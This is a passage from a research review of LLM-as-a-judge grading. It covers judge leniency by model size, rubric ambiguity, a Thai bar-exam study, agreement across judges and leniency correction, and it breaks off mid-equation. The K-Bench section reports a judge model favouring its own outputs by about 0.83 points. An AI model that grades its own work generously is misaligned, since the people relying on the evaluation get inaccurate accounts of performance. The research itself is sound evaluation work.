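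The four models come from four companies, so the study cannot isolate the effect of size. But Gemini 1.5 Flash was the lighter, faster model in its family, and Yoshida notes that a more capable model in the same series might respond differently. If so, adding detail to a rubric could widen the gap between smaller and larger judges, because only the larger ones would make full use of it.

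## Whether larger judges grade more leniently

People who worry about larger judges often say that these judges read criteria more liberally. This could mean that the judges give higher scores, or that they apply criteria the rubric does not contain. A judge that adds to the rubric can lower a score by adding a requirement, such as deducting a point for the missing router warning, or raise it by adding an allowance, such as forgiving a vague description of the reset button. Average scores therefore measure leniency but not how much a judge adds to the rubric.

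### Passing an answer when in doubt

*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of leniency. It compared thirteen judges, of which eleven were language models, from Gemma 2B to GPT-4 Turbo, and two were simple text-matching rules. The judges marked nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions as correct or incorrect, with the accepted answers in the prompt. Human graders agreed almost perfectly, so the task left little room for interpretation.

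Thakur and colleagues assume that a judge knows the right verdict with probability $P_c$ and otherwise guesses, choosing "correct" with probability $P_+$. A $P_+$ above 0.5 means that the judge tends to pass an answer when in doubt. Its chance of passing a wrong answer is then

$$(1 - P_c)\,P_+.$$

The last column of the table applies this formula to their estimates.

| Judge | $P_c$ | $P_+$ | Chance of passing a wrong answer |
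|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0.74 | 0.87 | 23% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.66 | 0.99 | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.77 | 0.82 | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.88 | 0.82 | 10% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 0.69 | 9% |
| JudgeLM 7B | 0.68 | 0.19 | 6% |

They conclude that small models are more inclined than large ones to pass an answer when in doubt, but these figures only partly support that. The two Llama 3.1 models had the same $P_+$, and the larger one would pass about half as many wrong answers because it was in doubt less often. Llama 2 70B passed almost everything it was unsure about, and JudgeLM 7B, a small model trained for judging, usually failed answers when in doubt.

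The error analysis comes closer to showing that judges make unstated allowances. For example, one answer to a question about the Tudor monarchs gave "Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth" without their numbers. The researchers counted such incomplete answers as wrong, but GPT-4 Turbo caught only 33.9% of them and Llama 3 70B only 23.3%. Both caught more than 96% of answers that named the wrong person or thing. Even the best judges were generous about missing detail, but the analysis included no small judge for comparison.

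Thakur and colleagues also tried four prompts, from 45 to 301 tokens long. More guidance slightly improved agreement with humans for the best judges and reduced it for most others. They describe better judges as steadier across prompts but harder to steer, and attribute this to the best judges' own idea of a correct answer already matching the instructions. On a subjective rubric, a judge that is hard to steer could be a problem, because its own standard might differ from the one the rubric's author intended. The study used trivia questions, so it couldn't test for this problem.

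In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested ten more recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The judges checked 600 answers to difficult exam questions against the official answers. Accuracy averaged 96.5%, but switching models changed leniency, the share of a judge's errors that marked a wrong answer as correct, by up to 56.1 points. Replacing a minimal prompt with a detailed one lowered leniency by 28.9 points.

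These changes involve few answers. At 96.5% accuracy, a judge makes about 21 errors in 600 answers, so a change of 28.9 points in the share of errors is about six answers. When at least 90% of the judge configurations agreed on a verdict, the researchers treated it as correct, and they settled only the remaining 47 items by hand, so an "error" often means a disagreement with the other judges. The ten models do not form a series of increasing sizes, so the study can't link leniency to size.

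### Twelve judges and 977 essays

The most thorough measurement of leniency is in *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, August 2026), which audits LLM judges using methods developed for checking human examiners. Sunkavalli pre-registered the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the data. Twelve judges from four companies each scored 977 Portuguese essays three times. The essays were practice for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, and the rubric awards up to 200 points for each of five competencies, for a maximum of 1000.

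Sunkavalli defines severity relative to the average human score. Only the most lenient of the twelve judges, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged above the human scores, by 30 points. The other eleven averaged below them, and the harshest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was 189 points below. Every judge's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation ignores constant differences in severity, so Llama (0.50) and Sonnet (0.53) look similar by that measure, although their average scores differ by 219 points.

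The audit also covers 1,400 English essays, each scored by two trained raters. The two raters' averages differed by 0.7% to 1.0% of the scale, while the gap between the harshest and most lenient judge was 15% to 33%. The extremes of eleven judges will naturally be further apart than two raters, but after allowing for this, the judges' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the raters'.

Differences in severity between judges accounted for 16.7% of the variance in the Portuguese scores, compared with 0.2% in Lin's study of exam questions. Most of Lin's questions had official answers, and the judges came from only two companies, which may explain much of the difference. Another 14.3% of the variance in the Portuguese scores arose because judges differed in which essays they scored relatively high or low. Only 7.8% came from variation between repeated runs, so averaging several runs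 would leave most of the disagreement.

The human scores for the Portuguese essays come from websites where students submit practice essays, not from a panel of trained examiners. This makes claims that a judge is harsher than humans less certain than comparisons between judges, which don't depend on the human scores.

The audit measures only how high the scores are, since the judges returned numbers without explanations.

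### Larger and smaller models from the same family

Seven of the judges in Sunkavalli's study allow comparisons between product tiers of the same generation, although the study was not designed to test model size. The table shows how far each judge's average was from the human average.

| Judge | Portuguese essays (points out of 1000) | English essays (% of the scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −137 | −31.4 |
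| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | −21.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −127 | −17.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | −18.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | −17.8 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | −148 | −21.9 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | −63 | −16.7 |

These models form five pairs, each with a lower and a higher tier from the same generation, which gives ten comparisons across the two languages. The higher tier gave higher scores in nine of them. In the other, Sonnet 4.5 was 71 points more lenient than Opus 4.5 on the Portuguese essays.

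This is weak evidence that larger judges give higher scores. Tiers are only a rough guide to size, and three of the five pairs reuse the same three Claude models. Some gaps are very small, such as the 10 points between Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 in Portuguese. All seven judges scored below the humans, so the higher tiers were mostly less harsh than the lower ones and closer to the human scores. A larger judge could produce this pattern by recognising more of what the rubric rewards, without making any extra allowances.

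Tier also mattered less than generation for the Nova models. Nova 2 Lite, a newer small model, graded the Portuguese essays 125 points higher than Nova Lite did, a larger gap than the 85 points between Nova Lite and Nova Pro. Nova 2 Lite was also the most lenient of the eleven judges on the English essays.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* also found that judges tend to be harsh. It compared a cheaper and a higher-tier judge from each of three companies, and all six gave lower average scores than the human raters on six of the seven datasets with graded scales. Only the OpenAI pair, GPT-5.6 Luna and the higher-tier GPT-5.6 Terra, belongs to a single generation. On the ELLIPSE essays, where the cheaper judges rarely gave either of the top two levels, Terra matched the human score 5.7 percentage points more often than Luna. Terra may have done so by scoring higher, but accuracy alone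 doesn't show that.

### The same Claude models on a coding task

Haiku was the harshest of the three Claude 4.5 models on the essays in both languages, but it was the most generous in a study of coding agents. In *Taming Scylla* (Villmow, 2026), Opus, Sonnet and Haiku judged seven attempts to write a script that prints "Hello, World!". Haiku's scores ranged from 0.93 to 1.00, and five were perfect. Sonnet's ranged from 0.90 to 1.00. Opus was the strictest, with scores from 0.93 to 0.96.

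With only 21 judgments of one trivial task, this result is weak evidence of how the models usually grade. All seven scripts worked, so the scores differed only on minor points. Opus deducted points for leftover cache files that Haiku overlooked. The scoring scheme penalizes unnecessary files and lists cache files as a fault worth up to 0.05, so Opus was enforcing a written criterion. Villmow also considers the perfect scores too lenient. In this case, the larger judge's lower scores came at least partly from following the rubric more closely.

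### New versions and reworded rubrics

Replacing a judge with a newer version changed severity in every case that Sunkavalli tested.

| Old and new judge | Change in average score on the Portuguese essays |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

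All five changes were larger than chance would explain, and the largest was 13% of the scale. Scores rose twice and fell three times, so newer judges were not consistently more lenient. The changes also reversed the order of the Claude models, as Sonnet was 71 points more lenient than Opus at version 4.5 but 42 points harsher at version 4.6.

Agreement with human scores clearly changed in four of the five cases, although Sunkavalli had predicted that severity would change and agreement would not. All the judges ran on one hosting platform, so changes in how it runs the models may have contributed. The platform also cut off access to Sonnet 4 during the study, so that model has no English results.

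The audit also tested whether the order of the judges depends on the rubric's wording. Eleven judges scored a sample of the essays again with a paraphrased rubric. Kendall's $\tau$ compares two rankings by counting the pairs that keep their order ($C$) and the pairs that swap ($D$):

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}.$$

In Portuguese, $\tau$ was 0.89, which means that about 3 of the 55 pairs formed by the eleven judges swapped order. In English it was 0.56, or about 12 pairs. In English, then, which judge was harsher depended partly on the wording, so the English comparisons between tiers are weaker evidence.

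The format of the rubric also affected severity. When the judges gave the Portuguese essays one overall score instead of five separate ones, their severity changed by −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores, depending on the judge. A judge's severity under one rubric therefore does not reliably predict its severity under another.

### Adjusting scores with anchor essays

Severity is easier to correct than other errors. If a judge's average error is $b$, its overall error can be split into two parts:

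$$\text{RMSE}^2 = b^2 + s^2,$$

where RMSE is the root-mean-square error and $s$ is the error that would remain after removing the average. Sonnet 4.6 had the largest RMSE of the twelve judges, 243 points, but 189 of severity leaves only about 153. Llama 3.3 70B had an RMSE of 183 and an average error of 30, which leaves about 181. By this calculation, the harshest judge would have the smallest error after adjustment and the most lenient judge the largest.

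In practice, $b$ has to be estimated from an anchor set, a sample of essays with human scores. Sunkavalli tested this on essays outside the anchor set, in an analysis added after the pre-registration. Without adjustment, the judges' average RMSE was 191 points. Subtracting the average error reduced it to 167 with 10 anchor essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. A linear adjustment, which also rescales the scores, reduced it to 154 with 100 essays. Most of the benefit came from the first 30 essays, and the remaining error was large because each judge disagreed with the human scores about particular essays.

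With a pass mark of 600 and no adjustment, 56% of all the essays passed on their human scores but failed on Nova Lite's. Adjustment with 100 anchor essays cut this share to 10%, but Nova Lite then passed 16% that should have failed, so about a quarter of the essays still got the wrong result.

Anchor essays can also show when a new version has changed a judge's severity. Scoring the same 20 essays with the old and new versions would detect each of the four larger changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point change between Opus versions would take about 100 essays.

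Subtracting a constant works less well if severity depends on the essay's quality. On average, the judges scored the weakest fifth of the Portuguese essays 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Sunkavalli calls this scale compression, but part of it is a statistical artefact. The essays with the highest human scores include some that scored high by luck, so a second grader would tend to score them lower. To avoid this, the audit grouped the English essays by one rater's scores and compared the judges with the other rater. Compression remained in two of the four essay sets, disappeared in one and reversed in the fourth.

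### Unstated criteria in judges' explanations

None of these adjustments depends on why a judge is severe. Finding out whether it added criteria requires comparing its explanations with the rubric, which few studies do.

Pan and colleagues provide the closest evidence on this question. They tested GPT-6.1-sol for silent value completion in 400 comparisons where the rubric did not determine a winner. The judge named a winner in 176 of them, and in 119 of those it did not state the extra assumption it needed, such as that completeness matters more than brevity. In a separate test on chat responses, it stated its assumption more often, in 29 of 36 verdicts. They report these checks for only one judge, so the results cannot show whether this behavior varies with model size.

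*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) prints some judges' explanations next to comments from human examiners. In one example, a candidate for the Thai bar reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law. One examiner gave the answer 1 point for that reason, while two others gave it 7 and 8. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed the same omission but gave the answer 5.5, placing it in the listed score level for a correct conclusion with acceptable reasoning. The three LLM judges' scores were all between 5.5 and 6, so they disagreed far less than the human examiners did. But this is a single example, and the study's judges are all frontier models.

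*Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) had five models, including GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, write their own rubrics for four datasets. It then checked how many of their criteria matched the human rubric.

| Information given to the model | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Task description only | 86% | 72% |
| Task description and example inputs | 80% | 59% |
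| Task description and examples of good and bad outputs | 68% | 76% |

In two of the three conditions, the smaller model had a larger share of proposed criteria that were absent from the human rubric. Each percentage is based on only about two dozen criteria. Also, a model that proposes extra criteria when asked to write a rubric may not add them when asked to follow one.

Biskupski and Kleber compared the quality of explanations from smaller and larger judges but did not count unstated criteria. No study found so far measures how often judges of different sizes over-interpret a rubric by citing criteria it does not contain. Human annotators could begin to measure this by marking which of the judges' stated reasons appear in the rubric.

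## What judges do where the rubric is silent

Researchers can study over-interpretation without relying on judges' explanations by finding a question that a rubric leaves open and seeing how each judge settles it. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, by Pawitsapak Akarajaradwong and colleagues, does this with 26 LLM judges and three human examiners. Most of the LLM judges, large and small, leaned the same way, while the examiners split.

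### Three questions from the Thai bar exam

Forty-two law students and practitioners sat a mock exam with three essay questions on partnership and company law, each worth 10 points. The researchers mixed in answers from eight language models without telling the examiners, who had written the questions and official answers themselves. All three examiners graded the answers of five participants, 15 answers in total, and the judges graded the same 15 at temperature 0. Every grader, human or model, had the question, the official answer, the candidate's answer and the Thai Bar Council's grading regulation, which sets these scores:

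| Quality of the reasoning | Wrong conclusion | Right conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Unusable | 0 | 0–1 |
| Somewhat acceptable | 1–2 | 2–5 |
| Acceptable | – | 5–6 |
| Good | 2–4 | 7–8 |
| Very good | – | 9–10 |

The regulation does not define these levels of reasoning, and the omission became apparent in the second question. In that question, a company had replaced its directors and registered the change, but the official gazette had not yet published the change. Two former directors bought 20 refrigerators in the company's name and kept them. The seller can still demand payment from the company, because Section 1023/1 of the Civil and Commercial Code protects outsiders who deal with a company in good faith.

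According to the researchers, three of the five candidates reached this conclusion without citing Section 1023/1. An examiner who thinks the citation is essential could call the reasoning unusable and give at most 1 point, while another could call it good and give 7 or 8.

### How the examiners and judges graded

The researchers studied three judges most closely: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for these judges and for the examiners. A negative value means less agreement than chance would produce.

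| Answers | Three examiners | Three main judges |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| The 5 answers to the second question | −0.34 | 0.68 |
| The 10 answers to the other questions | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| All except the 3 disputed answers | 0.73 | 0.79 |

One examiner, whom the paper calls A, caused most of the human disagreement. A gave the disputed answers 1, 1 and 2 points, while B and C gave them between 6 and 8. The sample is too small for precise figures. The 95% confidence interval for the examiners' 0.36 runs from −0.09 to 0.71.

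Akarajaradwong and colleagues averaged each of the 26 judges' scores on the three disputed answers. They counted an average of 5 or more as agreement with B and C, and 3 or less as agreement with A. By this rule, 22 judges agreed with B and C, including large and small models, open-weight and proprietary models, and models at every price level. Three fell in between. Only GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest model in its family, agreed with A. It averaged 2.33, but its scores were inconsistent, with two answers getting 1 and 0.5 points and the third 5.5.

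The 22 judges agreed less closely than this count suggests. Their averages ranged from 5.17 to 8.50, and only 16 fell between 6 and 8, the range B and C used. On the disputed answer from the previous section, the three main judges treated the missing citation as a moderate fault, which is a third way to handle a point the rubric doesn't cover.

In the paper's own table, the judges' averages on the other twelve answers ran from 4.71 to 7.41. About half were outside the examiners' range of about 5.5 to 6.3, although the paper says that all the graders' averages fell within it. As in Sunkavalli's essay audit, some judges were harsher than others, even where the regulation caused little dispute.

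For one of the three disputed answers, the graders may also have disagreed about what the candidate wrote. Claude credited the candidate with using Section 1023/1, but Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro noted that the answer did not cite it explicitly. A's comment was that the answer failed to distinguish registering the change from publishing it.

### Larger and smaller judges on the disputed answers

The researchers conclude that a judge's size did not affect which side it took. Their table of scores allows a closer check because it includes pairs of larger and smaller models from the same family and generation. Each cell gives the smaller model's average first.

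| Models | Three disputed answers | Other twelve answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | 6.83, 6.00 | 5.58, 5.92 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash, Pro | 6.83, 6.33 | 6.21, 5.21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Pro | 8.50, 5.83 | 7.08, 6.21 |
| Gemma 4 26B, 31B | 6.50, 5.17 | 6.54, 5.75 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, Pro | 7.83, 6.00 | 6.46, 6.25 |
| Qwen 3.6 Flash, Max | 6.00, 4.67 | 5.04, 6.71 |

In all six pairs, the larger model scored the disputed answers lower than the smaller model did. In every pair except DeepSeek, the gap was smaller or reversed on the other twelve answers, so general severity doesn't fully explain the difference. Larger judges may have treated the missing citation as a more serious fault.

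This is only weak evidence of drift with size. All three answers are to the same question, so they are little more than one test. Replacing GPT-5.4 Mini with the smaller Nano would also reverse the result for that family. Section 1023/1 is the decisive provision in the official answer, so a judge that deducts points when an answer omits it may be using the materials more carefully, not adding a requirement of its own.

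The two most extreme averages, 2.33 and 8.50, both came from small models, and some small judges had trouble applying the regulation. In its explanations, GPT-5.4 Mini described the reasoning as wrong or incomplete, but it gave high scores because the conclusion was right. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each of the 15 answers either 3.5 or 7.5. Pan and colleagues found that when criteria conflicted, less capable judges, those that did not reason first, invented a majority rule, even where the instructions told them not to name a winner.

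For each of the eight models that sat the exam, the researchers compared how closely its scores as a judge followed those of B and C with how closely they followed A's. Models with higher exam marks tended to lean less towards B and C, with a correlation of −0.34. The researchers call this exploratory because it rests on eight models and is not statistically significant. It also runs against their introduction, which says that greater capability may push judges further from A's reading.

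### Withholding the official answer

Part of the judges' agreement came from the official answer. When the researchers withheld it from the three main judges, alpha on all 15 answers fell from 0.77 to 0.47, and when they withheld the regulation instead, alpha fell to 0.57. Lin also found that judges depended more on the official answer than on the written criteria.

The paper points out that 0.47 is still higher than the examiners' 0.36, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the examiners had the official answer. The examiners' figure is also low mainly because of A's scores on three answers, and the difference is well within the margin of error.

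### How agreement can hide a minority reading

Someone who used only the three main judges would see high agreement and have no reason to suspect that a trained examiner might give one of the answers 1 point. Adding most of the other judges would not reveal this either. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* describes the general problem of a model settling on one meaning of a term that has several legitimate ones. The paper argues that institutions usually have a procedure for challenging their interpretation of a rule, but a model's answer often comes without one.

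The usual way of choosing a judge makes this worse. Akarajaradwong and colleagues note that picking the judge that agrees best with a human panel favours the majority's reading. Averaging the human scores also hides their disagreement. The examiners' averages on the disputed answers were 5.3, 5.0 and 4.8, although no examiner gave any of these answers a score between 2 and 6. A judge that gave each one a 5 would therefore look almost perfect.

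A's scores are less clearly a legitimate reading of the regulation. The regulation tells examiners to score each issue in a question separately, and the official answer gives 5 points to each of the question's two parts. Section 1023/1 matters only for the first part. In the answer where A's comment mentions only the missing section, the candidate also reached the right conclusion on the second part, but A gave the whole answer 1 out of 10. Even a strict view of the omission does not explain that score unless A also found the reasoning in the second part unusable.

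Three examiners are also too few to show how common A's view is. If one examiner in 26 shared it, a panel of 26 judges in which only one took A's view would be representative. The researchers describe their figures as one panel's measurement, from three questions in one area of Thai law under one rubric.

### Agreement among judges and agreement with people

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, shows the same risk outside law. It compared five judges with three human raters on 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. The table gives the average correlation between pairs of graders.

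| Criterion | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |

Task quality is the only criterion that graders can check against explicit requirements. On that criterion, judges agreed with people 88% as well as people agreed with each other. On the two criteria the paper classes as subjective, the figures were 58% and 66%, even though the judges agreed with each other about as well as people did. The judges seem to share a standard that differs from the human one, although Mukherjee and colleagues say they cannot rule out label noise or ambiguous answers as the cause.

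They also tested whether adding judges would solve the problem. They treated each set of scores as a vector and measured the angle $\theta$ between the judges' scores and the average of two human raters, where

$$\cos\theta = |r|$$

and $r$ is the correlation. For linguistic acceptability, a single judge was 75.4° from the human average, and the third human rater was 64.4° from it. Averaging more judges reduced the angle, but by less each time, and the researchers estimate that an unlimited number would reach only 66.5°. These angles correspond to correlations of about 0.25 for one judge, 0.43 for the human rater and 0.40 for the unlimited panel. A large panel would therefore be nearly as good as one extra person, a milder conclusion than the paper's emphasis on a lasting gap suggests.

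The five judges were all large models, so these results are weak evidence about the effect of size. In a second dataset, on health advice, the 14 judges included several proprietary models and open-weight models with 12 to 671 billion parameters. Neither size nor openness explained which judges agreed with each other.

### When judges disagree with each other

*Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models* (Gaggioli, Casaburi and colleagues, 2025) reached a different conclusion from the Thai study. Five models each graded 67 Italian psychology essays three times. The essays proposed projects to improve well-being. There was no reference answer, and the rubric described coherence, originality, feasibility and pertinence in broad terms such as "some innovative elements". The models' total scores agreed little with one another, and the researchers infer that each model relies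 on its own hidden rubric.

Much of their evidence comes from Kendall's $W$, which measures how similarly $m$ graders rank $n$ essays:

$$W = \frac{12S}{m^2(n^3-n)}.$$

Here $S$ measures how much the essays' total ranks differ. Agreement was weak for coherence and originality (0.29 each) and almost absent for feasibility (0.08) and pertinence (0.07). But in this basic form, $W$ is also zero when every grader gives every essay the same score, because all the total ranks are equal. On pertinence, Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 gave almost every essay the same score. Each averaged 6 out of 6, and their correlations with human scores could not be calculated, as happens when scores do not vary. Claude's $W$ across its own three runs was therefore 0.00, even though its scores barely changed, if at all.

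The models differed in leniency, with average totals out of 30 ranging from 25.6 for Mistral 24B to 29.1 for Claude. But each model's totals had a standard deviation of only 0.6 to 0.8 points, so random variation could explain much of the disagreement about which essays were better. The models may still have applied hidden rubrics, but these scores are not enough to show it. The human scores were also bunched near the top, and Gaggioli and colleagues could not measure agreement between the two human raters because nobody had recorded who scored which essay.

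Several differences could explain why the Thai judges agreed more. They had an official answer with a definite legal conclusion, and withholding it reduced their agreement sharply. The Thai answers also varied widely in quality, with scores from 0 to 10, which makes high agreement easier. The Italian essays had neither advantage, and the models that graded them were older.

Judges can also disagree when they apply short rules. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tested five judges on 56 rules written in ordinary language. Each judge decided whether a rule had been followed, first without guidance and then with instructions to read the rule broadly or narrowly. Where the two instructions led to opposite verdicts, the judge's unguided verdict showed which reading it used by default. That default varied with the model and the rule, and the judges disagreed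 on many rules.

Models may also disagree in the same places as people. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had 13 models and three human coders label 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. They measured disagreement among the models on each text as

$$2p(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the share of models that gave the text a positive label. In the seven studies where people agreed more, this averaged 0.075 on texts that the human coders labelled unanimously and 0.250 on texts that divided them. The other seven studies showed almost the same pattern.

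Disagreement among models was therefore a useful sign of ambiguity, unlike in the Thai study. The models still mostly agreed, since two dissenters among 13 would produce a value of about 0.25. A two-to-one split among the human coders would give 0.44, but the researchers selected these texts because the coders disagreed on them.

### Filling the gap in the rubric

If an unclear rubric causes disagreement, a clearer one should reduce it. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote one codebook with clearer definitions, explicit rules for what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the human coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most recent models also agreed more with the coders, but Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, two of the smallest, did worse.

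*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar divide when judges graded emotional-support conversations. Rewriting the rubric around things a judge could count reduced the spread between strong judges by 85%, but barely changed the scores of a weak 7B judge. In both studies, vague wording caused much of the disagreement among capable judges, while the weakest judges could not use the added detail. This supports the earlier suggestion that a clearer rubric can widen the gap between small and large judges.

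Clarifying a rubric can also lead judges to agree on the wrong reading. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had five judges apply rubrics from three datasets, then asked Claude Opus 5.5 to rewrite the clauses the judges disagreed on most. On SummEval, this raised the judges' alpha by 0.069. Rewriting other clauses in the same way had little effect, so the disagreement did point to unclear wording. But the judges' agreement with human experts did not detectably change. Claude had no information about which reading the experts had used. On the other two datasets, the rewriting had no clear effect on either kind of agreement.

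Han and Kim also measured repeat stability before and after making the rubric clearer. If vague wording made larger judges less stable, the clearer rubric should have improved their stability the most. On SummEval, the share of repeated gradings that differed rose from 8.6% to 11.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 6.2% to 9.2% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, but it fell for all three smaller judges. On the other datasets, both larger judges became slightly more stable. The five judges had different reasoning settings, so these differences may not be due to size.

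Rubric writers can prevent misreadings by deciding disputed points in advance. *SoK* (2026), a survey of methods for grading legal answers, finds that a rubric written for the task improves agreement between automatic and human grades more than anything else does. For the Thai question, one added line could state how many points an answer loses for omitting Section 1023/1. Where the rubric leaves a point undecided, Han and Kim suggest using disagreement between judges to find the unclear clauses, and a small set of human scores or the original grading instructions to decide what they should mean.

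## Using one rubric with open-weight and proprietary judges

Someone who develops a rubric with one judge and later grades with another needs to know which results will carry over. In several benchmarks, more than one judge graded the same outputs. The ranking of the tested models usually changed little between judges, but their scores often differed enough to change which models passed.

### Rankings and pass marks

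*K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 178 requests that users had sent to a commercial research agent for scientists. Three judges from different companies opened the files each model produced and scored the work from 0 to 10. The rubric defines 8 as work that a scientist in the field would accept with minor edits, so the judge has to decide what such a scientist would accept.

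The judges ranked the nine models in nearly the same order, with a Kendall's $W$ of 0.955. For three judges, this corresponds to an average rank correlation between pairs of

$$\bar\rho = \frac{mW - 1}{m - 1} = \frac{3 \times 0.955 - 1}{2} \approx 0.93.$$

They disagreed about the level.

| Judge | Average score | Models averaging 8 or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.37 | 0 |
| Grok 4.5 | 6.24 | 2 |
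| Qwen3.8-Max | 6.38 | 2 |

GPT-5.6 Sol rated 22.2% of the work fully successful, while Qwen3.8-Max rated 48.9% that way. No human scored the work, so the study cannot show which judge's rate is right. A majority vote does not settle this either. When two judges accepted a piece of work and one rejected it, GPT-5.6 Sol was the one that rejected it in 311 of 335 cases, so the vote mostly reflected the standard that the other two shared.

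The judges' scores differed by an average of 0.59 points for communication and 1.47 for scientific accuracy. Vague rubric wording is only one possible cause. A judge has to know the science to score accuracy, so judges with different knowledge would disagree however the rubric was worded.

Despite the high $W$, the judges also disagreed about first place. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the nine models under test, was the only judge to rank itself first. Its average score for Claude Opus 5 was 6.40, compared with 8.15 from Grok and 8.29 from Qwen. After adjusting for general strictness, Brueckner and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol favoured its own work by 0.83 points, about twice the gap between the top two models in the pooled ranking. They had removed the models' names, but a judge may still give higher scores to work in its own style.

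In *MA-Bench*, three proprietary judges graded the same 216 military planning briefs by ten models. The average score was 0.468 under GPT-5.6, 0.508 under Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.561 under Claude Opus 5. *MA-Bench* describes the differences between judges as roughly constant, but Gemini's offset ranged from 0.010 to 0.079 depending on which model wrote the brief. This variation moved first place from Claude Opus 5 to GPT-6 Astra, although their scores were too close to be sure which ranked first.

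Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for comparing open-weight and proprietary judges. In *LEXRUBRIC*, they graded 18 models' answers to 649 Chinese legal questions against 12,337 yes/no criteria. Their main judge was the open-weight Qwen3.6-27B, and they repeated the grading with three other judges. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their results, using 70% as an illustrative pass mark.

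| Judge | Weights | Kendall's $\tau$ with Qwen3.6-27B | Average score | Models at 70% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open | – | 54.4% | 4 |
| GLM-5.1 | Open | 0.974 | 51.3% | 4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | 0.987 | 45.3% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | Proprietary | 0.987 | 52.4% | 4 |

Changing the judge swapped the order of only one or two of the 153 pairs of models. But the same four models would pass under three of the judges, and none would pass under Kimi K2.6. The largest gap in average score was between two open-weight judges, and GPT-5's average fell between theirs. In this comparison, whether a judge was open-weight did not reliably predict how strictly it scored.

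The judges were also instructed to fail an answer if matching it to the criterion would require "excessive interpretation". In one printed example, the criterion required the answer to point out that two people might be suspected of certain counterfeiting crimes. The answer said that their conduct fitted those crimes better than the one in question. The judge failed it because it did not directly say that they might be suspected, though a human grader might well have given the point. The instruction is itself vague, since it does not define how much interpretation is excessive. Kimi K2.6's lower scores could be due to a stricter reading of this instruction or to harsher grading in general.

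On a sample of 50 questions, Qwen3.6-27B agreed with three legal experts on 79.4% of individual criteria, with an average kappa of 0.589. Its ranking of the six models in that sample had an average $\tau$ of 0.80 with the experts' rankings. Judges agreed more with each other on the full set, but a ranking of six models from 50 questions is also less precise.

Offsets can vary even when every criterion requires a yes or no. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had two proprietary judges grade three research agents against the same 931 criteria.

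| Agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini DeepResearch | 0.692 | 0.810 | 0.118 |
| OpenAI DeepResearch | 0.620 | 0.771 | 0.151 |
| Grok3 DeepSearch | 0.579 | 0.618 | 0.039 |

Both judges ranked the agents in the same order, but Gemini DeepResearch's lead over OpenAI DeepResearch was statistically significant only under Sonnet. The judges disagreed on 27.9% of the criteria about critical analysis, compared with 14% to 15% of those about listing items or depth. This fits the idea that judges differ more when they have to supply part of the standard themselves, but the categories are rough because they come from a keyword search.

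### Correcting for a judge's leniency

A researcher who knows how lenient a judge is can subtract that leniency from its scores. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) builds this correction into a benchmark of 820 reasoning problems. Five judges graded the answers of 53 test-takers, nearly all of which were AI models set to a particular level of reasoning effort.

The correction works in logits. For a score $p$ between 0 and 1,

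$$\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A score of 0.5 has a logit of 0, a score of 0.73 a logit of about 1, and a score of 0.27 a logit of about −1. Scores of exactly 0 and 1 would be infinite, so Patel and colleagues first move them slightly inwards. They then fit

$$y_{ijk} = a_j(\theta_i - b_j) + \gamma_k + \varepsilon_{ijk},$$

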